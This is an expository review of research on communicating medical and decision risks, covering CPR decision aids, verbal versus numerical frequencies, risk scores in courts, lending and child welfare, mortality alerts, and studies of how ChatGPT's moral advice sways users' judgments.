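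Most of the videos showed simulated chest compressions and the insertion of a breathing tube. Such images can make patients give more weight to the harms of CPR, even if they already knew the odds, and critics object that the images lead patients towards one choice. The trials give conflicting evidence on how much the images matter. In one trial of 150 people with advanced cancer, 20% of those who watched a video wanted CPR, compared with 48% of those who had an ordinary discussion. In another trial of 56 cancer patients, 17% of those who watched a video wanted CPR, compared with 16% of those who heard the same script without pictures. The second trial is the better test of the images because both groups heard the same words, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

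A trial with American veterans aged 70 or over shows that understanding can improve without much change in intention. In the group that read a handout about CPR and watched a film, 63% estimated the chance of survival correctly, compared with 32% of the control group. Yet 76% of the informed group wanted CPR, compared with 81% of the control group. Many of these men may have been willing to accept CPR at odds well below the true ones. CPR with a 10% chance of survival can seem worthwhile to someone who sees the alternative as certain death.

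The best evidence about decisions that hospital staff would act on comes from a larger trial in Switzerland. In *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 206 junior doctors at six hospitals to a workshop on either general communication skills or the use of a checklist and a decision aid. The decision aid contained pictures of CPR and of a patient on a ventilator, along with a graph of realistic outcomes. The doctors then discussed resuscitation with 2,663 patients. Afterwards, 50.0% of patients in the decision-aid group had a do-not-resuscitate order in their records, compared with 37.2% in the general-skills group.

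The decision-aid group also scored higher on a six-point test of knowledge about resuscitation (4.0 against 3.2) and felt less uncertain about their decision. They reported slightly more pressure, but the averages were very low in both groups (0.7 against 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 10). Because assignment was random, the main objection to the Denver study does not apply here. But the trial cannot show the effect of the odds alone, because they came with pictures, questions about the patient's values and a doctor with different training.

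The Swiss doctors' material also covered brain damage, which a survival figure leaves out. Becker and colleagues report that about 40% of people who survive a cardiac arrest in hospital have substantial neurological deficits. If a patient has a 15% chance of surviving, their chance of surviving without such deficits is about 0.15 × 0.6 = 9%. A patient who would not want to live with severe brain damage should compare the 9% with their threshold. As in the Montgomery case, which outcome the percentage describes can matter as much as how accurate it is.

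*Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect* (Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2026) followed up 1,340 of these patients after an average of 3.2 years. The difference in knowledge had disappeared, with both groups scoring 2.5 out of 6, but the decision-aid group still had more do-not-resuscitate orders. The first row of this table, calculated from the final numbers and the reported changes, gives the starting groups for the next two rows.

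| | Decision aid | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Had a do-not-resuscitate order at the time of the trial | 296 of 696 (43%) | 177 of 644 (27%) |
| Later changed from that order to CPR | 64 of 296 (22%) | 33 of 177 (19%) |
| Later changed from CPR to a do-not-resuscitate order | 19 of 400 (5%) | 47 of 467 (10%) |
| Had a do-not-resuscitate order at follow-up | 251 (36%) | 191 (30%) |

Bissmann and colleagues point out that more people in the decision-aid group went back to wanting CPR, and suggest that some of the original orders may have reflected acute illness or distress. But that group had more orders to reverse, and the rates of reversal were similar. The groups differed more clearly among patients who had originally wanted CPR, as those who had received usual care were about twice as likely to decide against it later than those in the decision-aid group. Perhaps the fuller discussion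 led some patients to a decision that others reached only after further illness. This is tentative, because the numbers are small and nearly a third of the patients interviewed in the original trial had died.

Only 35% of the patients the researchers reached by telephone remembered the original discussion. A do-not-resuscitate order can therefore remain in force after the patient has forgotten the facts behind it, or even the conversation. The original decision may still have been informed, but it is a weak basis for assuming that the patient would decide the same way now.

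### Words and numbers

Information about medicines often uses words to describe how common side effects are. In 1998, the European Commission suggested fixed meanings for five terms, from "very common" to "very rare". *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of these terms. Participants read a short leaflet that gave the frequency of a side effect either in words or in numbers, then estimated its probability. In some trials, they also rated how likely they would be to take the medicine.

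| Term | Official meaning | Estimates with words minus estimates with numbers | Increase in willingness with numbers (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 points | 1.45 |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 35 points | 0.90 |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 11 points | No result |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10 points | 0.39 |

These errors are large but understandable, because few people would ordinarily call something "common" if it happened to 2% of patients. Other words may not solve the problem. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients in general practice took "rarely" to mean 7.5% and "almost never" to mean 9.9%. Even when a reader knows what the official terms mean, they are too broad for some decisions. "Common" covers risks from 1% to just under 10%, so it does not help a patient decide if they would accept a 3% risk but refuse an 8% one.

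Participants who saw numbers also overestimated the probability, though by less. In the trials that reported it, only 9% to 50% of them gave the correct figure shortly after reading it. Some may have forgotten it, and others may have thought that their own risk was above average. Combining a word with a number does not remove the error. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read that a side effect was "very common" put its probability at 75% on average, while those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" put it at 54%.

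A change in belief could easily explain the greater willingness to take the medicine, since people who saw numbers thought the side effects were less likely. It is much less clear whether this willingness would lead more patients to take their medicines. In all but one of the trials, participants imagined being prescribed the drug, and none of the trials followed them up. Büchter and colleagues also cite an earlier review of information about the benefits and harms of medicines. That review found no significant overall effect on whether patients started or continued treatment, but its results were too imprecise to rule one out.

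### The rough meaning of a figure

If numbers reduce overestimates of harm, they might also reduce overestimates of benefit. *Communicating Information Concerning Potential Medication Harms and Benefits* (Blalock, Sage and colleagues, 2016) tested both effects with 999 people recruited online. Participants imagined that a doctor had prescribed them a drug for high cholesterol. They saw its side effects either as a plain list or with one of two sets of frequencies. They saw its benefit either in words ("It reduces the risk of having a heart attack or stroke") or with numbers.

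People were about 0.8 points more willing to take the drug, on a seven-point scale, when they saw numbers for its side effects, and about 0.5 points less willing when they saw numbers for its benefit. Wording without numbers had therefore led people to overestimate both the drug's dangers and its benefit.

Blalock and colleagues had predicted this from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people who read about a risk store both the exact words or numbers and a gist, the rough meaning they take away. The gist lasts longer in memory, and people rely mostly on it when they decide. A list of side effects without frequencies leaves the gist "this drug can harm me", which is a reason to avoid it. Adding "2 out of 100,000" changes the gist to "serious harm is very unlikely". A benefit described in words leaves the gist "this drug can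 help me", and adding a number changes it to "it helps only some people".

The theory also predicts that the exact figure will often make little difference. One group read that 14,000 out of 100,000 people would have a dry mouth and 2 would have serious muscle damage, and another group read figures half as large for every side effect. The two groups were equally willing to take the drug. That alone is weak evidence for the theory, because a rise in the risk of serious damage from 1 to 2 in 100,000 is too small to change many reasonable decisions. The groups also gave similar ratings of how likely the drug was to cause side effects, which is closer to what the theory predicts, since both sets of figures could leave readers with the same gist.

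The effect of a larger benefit on willingness to take the drug depended on the format. Participants who read that the drug would prevent 2,250 heart attacks or strokes per 100,000 people were no more willing to take it than those who read 1,125. When other participants saw the risk with and without the drug, a larger benefit did increase willingness. Blalock and colleagues conclude that this second format conveys benefit better. However, the formats also differed in the size of the benefits and the information given. In the second format, the drug reduced the risk from 5% to either 3.9% or 1.95%, so the larger reduction (3.05 percentage points) was nearly three times the smaller one (1.1 points). In the first format, the larger benefit was only twice the smaller one. Only the second format said that the risks covered ten years. Showing both risks may still be clearer, but this experiment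 cannot establish that because these differences could also explain the result.

The gist account might explain why, in Switzerland, the difference in do-not-resuscitate orders lasted longer than the difference in knowledge. A patient could forget the survival rate and still remember that CPR usually fails. But it is equally possible that nobody asked some of these patients again. If the account is right, testing whether patients can repeat a percentage measures only part of what they understand. Someone who has forgotten the figure but knows that most patients die understands more than someone who remembers "15%" but thinks that CPR usually works.

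### Numeracy

Many adults have low numeracy, meaning they struggle to understand and use numbers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of decision aids, cites a national survey in which a quarter of Americans could not say whether 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. About 30% could not convert 20 in 100 to a percentage. People with low numeracy tend to overestimate risks, and moods and verbal labels influence their judgments more than other people's.

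In *Numbers Matter to Informed Patient Choices*, Peters, Hart and colleagues (2014) found that giving risks as numbers improved understanding among both more and less numerate people. They had 905 American adults read about a hypothetical cholesterol drug. Without numbers, 69% of the less numerate participants and 66% of the more numerate ones overestimated the risk of side effects. With numbers, the proportions fell to 18% and 6%, though the less numerate were then three times as likely to overestimate.

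Participants who saw numbers were also more willing to take the drug, but the effect was smaller among less numerate middle-aged and older participants. This group may have relied more on other considerations, such as a general dislike of medicines. A person can estimate a risk accurately and still not use the estimate when deciding, so a test of understanding can't by itself show that a patient's choice is informed.

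### Personal risks before surgery

Unlike the drug experiments, which gave everyone the same figures, risk calculators give each patient individual estimates. In *Evaluation of a preoperative personalized risk communication tool* (2020), Hladkowicz, Yachnin and colleagues studied an app called PREDICT at a hospital in Ottawa. Patients entered information about their health on a tablet before seeing an anaesthetist. A statistical calculator, which the researchers had adjusted to the hospital's own outcomes, then estimated their risks of complications and death and how long they would stay in hospital. The first 90 patients received usual care and did not see their results. The next 93 received a printout of their results and could discuss it with the anaesthetist.

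Each patient chose one of five ranges for each of the three predictions, and an answer was correct if the range contained the calculator's estimate. Random guessing would score 20 out of 100 on average. Patients in the usual-care group scored 24 before the consultation and only 32 after it, which suggests that many people arrive for major surgery with little idea of their own risks. Among patients who saw the app's estimates, the score rose from 35 to 53. After adjustment for the higher starting score and for age and sex, the app group scored 14 points higher than the usual-care group. They were also more satisfied and no more anxious.

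Unlike the patients in Denver, the two groups in Ottawa were different people treated in different months, so something other than the app might explain part of the gap, although the researchers knew of no other change in practice. Even with the app, patients answered only about half of the questions correctly.

Nobody cancelled surgery because of the app. This is weak evidence about whether personal risks affect consent, because the patients were already scheduled for surgery and saw the anaesthetist only a week to a month beforehand. Hladkowicz and colleagues suggest that patients could use such a tool earlier, when they meet the surgeon and are usually still deciding.

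The test of understanding is also limited because it scores patients against the calculator's estimate, so a patient who remembers a badly calibrated estimate gets full marks. A test based on an AI system's predictions would have the same limit. Such tests measure whether communication succeeded, and the accuracy of the prediction needs separate evidence.

### When a changed decision is a better-informed one

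Pressure, frightening pictures and misunderstood figures can all change a patient's decision, so a changed decision is not enough to show that information helped. Information that helped should, at a minimum, have brought the patient's beliefs closer to the evidence and led to a choice that fits the patient's values at least as well as the old one.

Correcting only one of a patient's mistaken beliefs about a treatment can make their decision worse. Suppose a drug prevents a heart attack in 1 of every 100 people who take it and causes lasting muscle pain in 10. A patient considers a heart attack five times as bad as the pain. With accurate beliefs, the patient should refuse the drug, because the benefit is worth 1 × 5 = 5 and the harm is worth 10. If the leaflet uses only words, the patient might guess that the drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 100 people and causes pain in 60. The patient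 then compares 50 with 60 and still correctly refuses. But if the leaflet gives the true number for the pain and not for the benefit, the patient compares 50 with 10 and wrongly accepts.

Blalock and colleagues reported in 2016 that most medicine leaflets in the European Union gave some numbers for harms but none for benefits. Their results suggest that such leaflets make patients too willing to take a medicine. The leaflets increase patients' understanding of the risks, and each number may be accurate, but patients may still consent because they overestimate the benefit.

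Values are harder to check than beliefs, and researchers need to record them before presenting the risks. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, an online trial about statins, participants first rated how much they would mind getting heart disease, taking a pill every day and paying $50 a month. They then saw the drug's effect in one of several formats and decided whether to take it. With this design, researchers can check whether people who care most about heart disease are the ones who choose the pills, and whether the format changes the choices of people with the same values. Researchers in the Austin knee trial used a similar standard when they checked whether patients got the treatment they had said they wanted.

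The Swiss resuscitation trial does not fully meet that standard. Patients in the decision-aid group knew more and felt more certain, so many of the additional do-not-resuscitate orders were probably well informed. But people can be certain about a choice that doesn't suit them, and neither the trial nor the follow-up tested whether the orders matched values the patients had stated beforehand. The small increase in felt pressure also calls for some caution, although it can hardly explain a difference of 13 percentage points.

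Better information can also reduce the use of treatments that doctors recommend. Blalock and colleagues warn that numbers for benefits may make patients more reluctant to start or continue a medicine, which creates an ethical dilemma for the people who treat them. If the lower benefit figure in their experiment is right and 10,000 people refuse the drug after reading it, about 112 of them will have a heart attack or stroke that the drug would have prevented. The others would have taken it without avoiding either, and each of the 10,000 can reasonably decide that a benefit of about 1% is too small. The courts in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* did not accept a patient's likely refusal as a reason to withhold information.

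## Risk scores and the people who decide for others

A patient who misjudges a risk bears most of the consequences. Judges, loan officers, caseworkers and doctors each make decisions for many other people, so a small change in how they treat a risk score can affect thousands.

### Separating estimates from decisions

Green and Chen trained two models for their experiment. One used records of 47,141 felony defendants to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. The other used records of 45,218 home-improvement loans to predict whether a borrower would default. Both models were only moderately accurate, about the same as those that courts and lenders use. When one defendant in a pair had broken the terms of release and the other had not, the first model gave the higher risk score to the one who had broken them 67% of the time.

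Participants recruited online read short profiles of defendants or of people applying for a government loan. Half also saw the model's score, a percentage in steps of ten, with no recommendation. Some participants decided whether to detain or release each defendant, or whether to reject or approve each loan. Others only estimated each person's risk and earned a bonus for accuracy.

Green and Chen kept these two tasks apart because asking people for an estimate would have made them think about risk, as the score itself might. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score at the same estimated risk. If the score affected only beliefs, people should be equally likely to detain a defendant with an estimated risk of 60% whether or not they had seen a score.

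The rates at a fixed risk in this table come from the curves that Green and Chen fitted to the decisions.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Defendants** | | |
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Detained, at an estimated risk of 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Detained, at an estimated risk of 60% | 70% | 79% |
| **Loan applicants** | | |
| Average estimated risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
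| Rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Rejected, at an estimated risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% |

People who saw the loan scores thought applicants were much less likely to default than people who didn't see them, yet both groups rejected about as many. On the fitted curves, rejection becomes more likely than approval when people estimate the risk of default at about 69% without the score and 52% with it. By the threshold formula, people without the score treated turning away a reliable borrower as about 2.2 times as bad as lending to someone who defaults, and people with the score treated the two mistakes as about equally bad. These ratios are rough because few applicants had estimated risks that high.

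The detention scores instead made decisions follow the estimated risk more closely. People released more of the low-risk defendants and detained more of the high-risk ones, but the point at which detention became more likely than release stayed at about 45%.

Green and Chen report that the change in weighting increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 points. The figures come from simulating decisions about more than 4,000 people and comparing the behaviour in the experiment with a hypothetical case in which the scores changed only people's estimates. The gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 points in the hypothetical case and 7.5 points with the change in weighting, a relative increase of about a third. Loan rejections rose from 14.9% to 23.2%, a relative increase of more than half. With no score,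 the simulated rejection rate was 22.2%, so introducing the score raised rejections by only one point overall, and applicants mainly lost the extra loans that better predictions should have brought them.

In the simulation, the change in weighting reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail might welcome this more than someone who mainly wants equal treatment would. Participants did not seem to notice the change in their weighting. Those who had seen a score gave more weight to risk in their decisions, but afterwards expressed less support for basing such decisions on risk than those who had not seen one.

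The conclusion about weighting assumes that the people who made decisions had the same beliefs as those who made estimates. The estimators had to name a percentage and earned money for accuracy, so they had more reason to adopt the score. If the people deciding on loans had ignored the score and kept believing that the average risk was 38.5%, they would have rejected about 22% of applicants, which is close to what happened. Rejections tended to fall, or rise less, for the applicants whose estimated risk fell most, so the people deciding did not ignore the score completely. But they may have only partly believed it, in which case the true effect on weighting would be smaller than 8.3 points. Asking the same people for decisions first and estimates afterwards would help settle this.

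The sample also limits the conclusion, because the participants were online workers who took about 19 minutes over 30 or 40 cases. None of them would have to explain a decision to an appeal court, or read in a newspaper that a person they had released had killed someone. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as lay people, and that earlier experiments with lay participants produced racial patterns similar to those in judges' real use of scores. This is a good reason to look for the effect in courts, but its size there could be quite different.

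### Favouring whatever has a number

A score might change how people weigh a risk against other considerations simply because only the risk has a number. A judge may see "40%" next to a defendant's name but no figure for the chance that the defendant will lose a job or a home while in jail.

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. In the experiment closest to risk scores, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was 95% likely to advance in the company and 70% likely to stay. The other was 80% likely to advance and 90% likely to stay. Participants saw these likelihoods as percentages, as words such as "almost certain" and "likely", or as percentages for one quality and words for the other. Whenever words appeared, a key gave the percentage each one stood for.

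When both qualities were shown as percentages, 28% of participants chose the engineer who was more likely to advance, and when both were described in words, 33% did. The share rose to 44% when only the likelihood of advancing was a percentage, and fell to 22% when only the likelihood of staying was. Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation". A change in belief could explain the choices in the experiments on medicine leaflets, but it is a much weaker explanation here, because the key gave participants the same information in every version. Most of the difference probably comes from how much weight participants gave each quality.

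Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to the ease of comparing numbers. It is easy to see that 90 is 20 more than 70, but harder to say how far "highly likely" is from "likely". The effect was weaker when the numbers were awkward, such as 51/68 instead of 75/100, which supports this explanation. It was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, while measured skill with numbers made no difference. People did not seem to infer that a quality must be important just because someone had measured it. When asked about a choice between restaurants, they were about equally likely to say cost mattered more than travelling time, whichever of the two was given as a number.

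The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Participants hired another person to answer trivia questions and were paid for each correct answer that person gave. They saw each candidate's scores on a maths game and a game about angles, one as a number and the other as a bar. The maths score better predicted trivia performance, and participants earned 6% less when only the angles score was a number. In another experiment, people favoured the quantified feature just as much when it was given as a range, such as a price of $25 to $45. An honest range around a risk score may therefore convey its ambiguity without reducing the extra weight people give it because it is a number.

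No AI system supplied the numbers in these experiments, and none of the choices was about detention. The explanation fits Green and Chen's detention results quite well, since people who can compare risks more easily should respond more to differences between them. It fits the loan results less well, because people there became more cautious at every level of risk and their sensitivity to differences hardly changed. Green and Chen suggest that people already think about risk when deciding whether to release a defendant but not when deciding whether to help a homeowner, so seeing a score for the risk of default may give them a new worry.

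If the missing numbers are the problem, adding them might help. Choices in the promotion experiment were similar whether both qualities had percentages or neither did. A court could display the chance that a detained defendant will lose a job next to the chance that a released one will be arrested. Nobody seems to have tested this with judges, and it would not work for everything that matters. A defendant's liberty has value even if detention would not lead to the loss of a job or home, and that value has no obvious percentage.

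### New estimates and the same decisions

Doctors who see a prediction have often changed their estimates but not their recommendations. In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016), Sacks and colleagues gave a national sample of surgeons four detailed cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. The surgeons estimated the chances of recovery and of serious complications or death, with and without an operation, and rated how likely they were to recommend operating. A randomly chosen group also saw figures from a risk calculator. Their risk estimates differed from those of the other surgeons, but they were about as likely to recommend surgery.

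Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, found the same pattern with predictions they attributed to a machine-learning algorithm. They asked 51 oncologists about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress, and whether they would discuss the patient's wishes for future treatment. They then saw the algorithm's prediction and answered again.

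The prediction raised the share of accurate estimates from 54.9% to 75.8%. But the oncologists changed only about one of their 153 recommendations on palliative care (0.7%) and about two of their 153 on discussing future treatment (1.3%).

One possible reason is a ceiling effect, in which nearly everyone has already chosen an option, so few people are left to switch to it. The recommendations made before the prediction show how much a ceiling effect could explain.

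| Life expectancy of the patient | Referred to palliative care | Would discuss future treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| 21 months | 72.5% | 82.4% |
| 35 months | 43.1% | 64.7% |

Almost all the oncologists had already referred the sickest patient, so referrals for that patient could hardly rise. But more than half had not referred the patient with 35 months to live, so a ceiling effect cannot explain why they didn't change their minds.

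The distance between a patient's estimated survival and each oncologist's threshold explains more. Suppose an oncologist refers patients who probably have less than a year to live. Learning that a patient has 35 months rather than 50 makes the estimate much more accurate but still gives the oncologist no reason to refer. The same oncologist would refer the sickest patient whether the estimate was four months or eight. The patient with 21 months was more likely to be near somebody's threshold, so it is more surprising that decisions didn't change in that case. Some oncologists may have had no threshold at all, because guidelines recommend both steps for every patient with cancer this advanced.

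The oncologists may also have believed the prediction less than their new estimates suggest. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of a figure based on a published index, and the most helpful version of the prediction was a range around that figure, such as 18 to 24 months for the patient whose figure was 21 months. An oncologist could therefore score well by repeating what was on the screen. They named the algorithm as the main influence on their estimate in only about a fifth of cases. They had also made a recommendation for the same patient moments before, so some may have wanted to stay consistent with it.

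Sacks and colleagues' results are harder to explain away. The surgeons who saw the calculator had not first answered without it, and the cases were uncertain enough for their answers to move in either direction. A graded rating can also show a small shift that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Distance from the threshold may still matter, because a surgeon has to weigh the risks of operating against those of not operating. A lower estimate of the surgical risk changes little if the surgeon already believes that the patient will probably die without an operation.

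As with the loan decisions, the surgeons' estimates changed but their decisions did not. Green and Chen could conclude that the weight people gave to risk had probably changed, because their study included 300 applicants with different estimated risks. People without the score rejected fewer of the applicants with lower risks, so better estimates alone should have reduced rejections. Four surgical cases or three patients with cancer are too few to show how decisions vary with estimated risk. The doctors may have given risk the same weight as before, or a change in weight may have cancelled out the change in their estimates.

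### Scores in child-welfare meetings

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a model that uses 460 facts from child-welfare and public-benefit records to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports. For a random subset of the reports, the team could see the score and was supposed to look at it after reaching an initial view.

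Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and found those in the middle unhelpful. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me". One team, unsure whether to investigate, thought a score of 8 matched their own indecision. But children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, so an 8 didn't mean the case could go either way. Even children with a score of 20 had only a 35% chance. The screen displayed these percentages next to the score, but the teams discussed only the score.

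It can be sensible to ignore a middling score when it is close to the risk caseworkers already expected, because it gives them little reason to change their estimate. However, they most needed help with ambiguous cases, and middling scores didn't provide it. Extreme scores were more informative, but caseworkers often already expected high scores for families with a long history of contact with the agency.

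Caseworkers accepted a score without criticism when it agreed with their decision, but usually looked for reasons the model was wrong when it disagreed. This is a biased way to treat evidence, although some of their reasons were good. The model did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect an injury that a teacher had just noticed. Removal from home also differs from the harm that an investigation is meant to prevent, and it depends partly on what the agency decides. A child at little risk of removal may still need a visit from a caseworker.

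Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both times towards intervention. One report of physical abuse lacked important details, and the team decided to investigate after seeing a score of 16. In the other case, which involved alleged sexual abuse, a team saw a score of 20 and decided to pass on new concerns to colleagues who already had an open case about the child. In another meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision not to investigate "because of the score".

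That worry could lower the threshold for investigation even among caseworkers who don't believe the score. If a child is harmed after a team has closed the case, a recorded score of 20 makes the team look negligent. An unnecessary investigation burdens the family but is unlikely to end a caseworker's career. The score may therefore make wrongly closing a case riskier for caseworkers without changing how much either mistake harms the child. The transcripts contain too few examples to establish how often this happens.

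Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that the scores had little influence. This is weak evidence, because their estimate is compatible with a 10-point increase in the score raising the odds of an investigation by almost 80%. And if caseworkers and the model were both good at identifying children in danger, scores and decisions should be associated to some extent even if the caseworkers never looked at the scores. The conversations are better evidence, though they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

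### Judges' selective use of scores

Judges also follow some scores and not others. According to research that Green and Chen review, judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, so detention rates stayed much higher than the tools' designers expected. Several studies found that risk scores increased racial disparities in detention, partly because judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than similar white defendants. Some judges resisted the tools because they disliked the idea of software replacing them or monitoring their work.

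In one simulated sentencing experiment with 340 judges, seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a relatively poor defendant and less likely to imprison a relatively well-off one. The judges may have given the assessment more weight when it counted against a poor person. Or they may have started with different estimates of the two defendants' risk, so that the same information raised one estimate and lowered the other. The experiment recorded only the sentences, so either explanation is possible.

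Officials are allowed to disregard a score in order to protect people from its errors, and sometimes this works. A caseworker who knows about a recent injury should be free to disregard a low score. But if officials disregard low scores more readily than high ones, or do so more often for white defendants, their decisions can be unequal even when the scores are equally accurate for everyone. An audit of the model alone would miss this. Auditors would also need to compare how often officials departed from the same score in each direction and for each group.

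### Alerts about patients who may die soon

Some hospitals use predictions to prompt a conversation instead of a final decision. Doctors often put off asking seriously ill patients what treatment they would want near the end of life, and many patients die without being asked. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. An algorithm predicted which patients were most likely to die within six months. The clinics started using the predictions at different, randomly assigned times, so the researchers could compare clinics that had started with those still waiting.

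The share of high-risk patients' visits followed by a documented conversation about the patient's goals rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. This is a large change in real practice, and random assignment makes it likely that the programme caused it. But the programme had several parts. Each week, clinicians received an email with the number of conversations they had held, a comparison with their colleagues, and a link to a list of up to six high-risk patients due the following week. On the morning of each visit, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having the conversation, unless the clinician had opted out.

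After adjustment, the increase for high-risk patients was 11.6 percentage points. Let s be the effect of the prediction alone and r the effect of the emails and reminders alone. Let i be any additional effect of combining them, which could be important because a reminder is more useful when it concerns the right patient. The trial measured only the total:

s + r + i = 11.6

Any values that add up to 11.6 fit the result equally well. The predictions might have had no effect without the reminders, or the reminders might have worked just as well for patients the clinicians had picked themselves. To separate these effects, researchers would need four groups: predictions alone, emails and reminders alone, both, and neither. Manz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate them, but suspect the automatic reminders mattered most.

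Even comparing those four groups would not isolate the effect of a stated probability. The list gave patients' names and the dates of any earlier conversations, but Manz and colleagues do not say that it included percentages, so the clinicians may have learned only that a patient was at high risk. To measure the effect of a stated probability, a study would have to show some groups the list with percentages and others the same list without them.

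Conversations also became more common among patients whom the algorithm had not flagged, rising from about 0.8% of visits to 2.8%. This increase of two percentage points was much smaller than the one for flagged patients. The unflagged patients were not on the list for that visit, so a prediction about them cannot have caused the increase. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians had got used to thinking about mortality. The weekly emails may also have encouraged clinicians to hold more conversations of any kind.

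*Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports an even larger increase at a community hospital in St Louis. When a model gave a patient a risk score above 0.25 for death or a move to hospice care, a member of the research team messaged the doctor about the raised risk. The share of patients with a documented discussion of their goals rose from 16% to 60% at this hospital, and from 11% to 16% among similar patients at three nearby hospitals without the messages. The increase was about 39 percentage points larger at the hospital with the messages.

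The comparison hospitals make a general trend an unlikely explanation, but Chi and colleagues did not assign hospitals at random, and the pandemic affected each hospital differently. The messages also encouraged the doctor to have the conversation and offered a choice of standard replies. A doctor might respond mainly because a colleague was waiting for an answer. Like the trial in Pennsylvania, this study cannot isolate the effect of the score.

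Doctors seem to need the prompt at least as much as the prediction. Parikh and colleagues' oncologists said, before seeing any prediction, that they would discuss future treatment in 82% of the invented cases. Without the programme, such conversations followed fewer than 4% of high-risk patients' visits in the Pennsylvania clinics. The figures are not directly comparable, since Manz and colleagues excluded patients who had already had a documented conversation. Still, a gap this large suggests that many doctors already believe they should have the conversation but don't get round to it. A more accurate estimate does not give them more time or make the subject easier to raise, but a well-timed text message may at least stop them from forgetting.

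These alerts also leave the final decision with the patient. A doctor who raises the subject too readily may cause some distress, but the patient can still ask for every available treatment. The threshold for prompting a conversation can therefore be much lower than the threshold for limiting treatment. Compared with the other hospitals, Chi and colleagues found no detectable effect on how many patients changed their resuscitation status, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. They also found no detectable increase in deaths within 30 days, which is mildly reassuring because a prediction of death can make death more likely if it leads doctors to withhold treatment.

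## Advice and stated confidence from AI systems on moral questions

A judge or doctor who receives a risk score must still decide what to do about the risk. When people ask a chatbot what they ought to do, it usually recommends an action, perhaps with reasons but without a probability. Most experiments on AI advice about moral questions test such recommendations. They measure whether people follow the advice, but seldom whether it changes what people expect to happen or how much they care about those outcomes.

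### What an AI label changes

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. One patient had a longer life expectancy and the other had more children to support. Before choosing, some participants read that an AI model had worked out which of these they cared about more, but the feedback was actually random. In an experiment with 322 people, those told that they cared more about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% of those who got no feedback, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the next experiment, with 369 people, the gap was five percentage points with AI feedback (45% against 40%) and 20 points when the same feedback supposedly came from "expert psychologists". Telling participants that they cared more about children had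 no detectable effect.

Advice about what is right had a much larger effect. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then showed Americans one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser, before asking them about a trolley dilemma. The advice influenced their judgments under both labels, and in the footbridge dilemma it reversed the majority's judgment.

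Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice. Many of them would have, so this figure alone is weak evidence that people underestimate the advice's influence. Stronger evidence is that the judgments they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so accurate answers should have been about the same in both groups. However, the analysis included only the 41% of recruits who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. People may remember advice better when they agree with it, which would exaggerate the effect.

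In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the footbridge experiment and removed the reasons from half of ChatGPT's answers. The table shows the share of 1,269 people who thought it right to push the man.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
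| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

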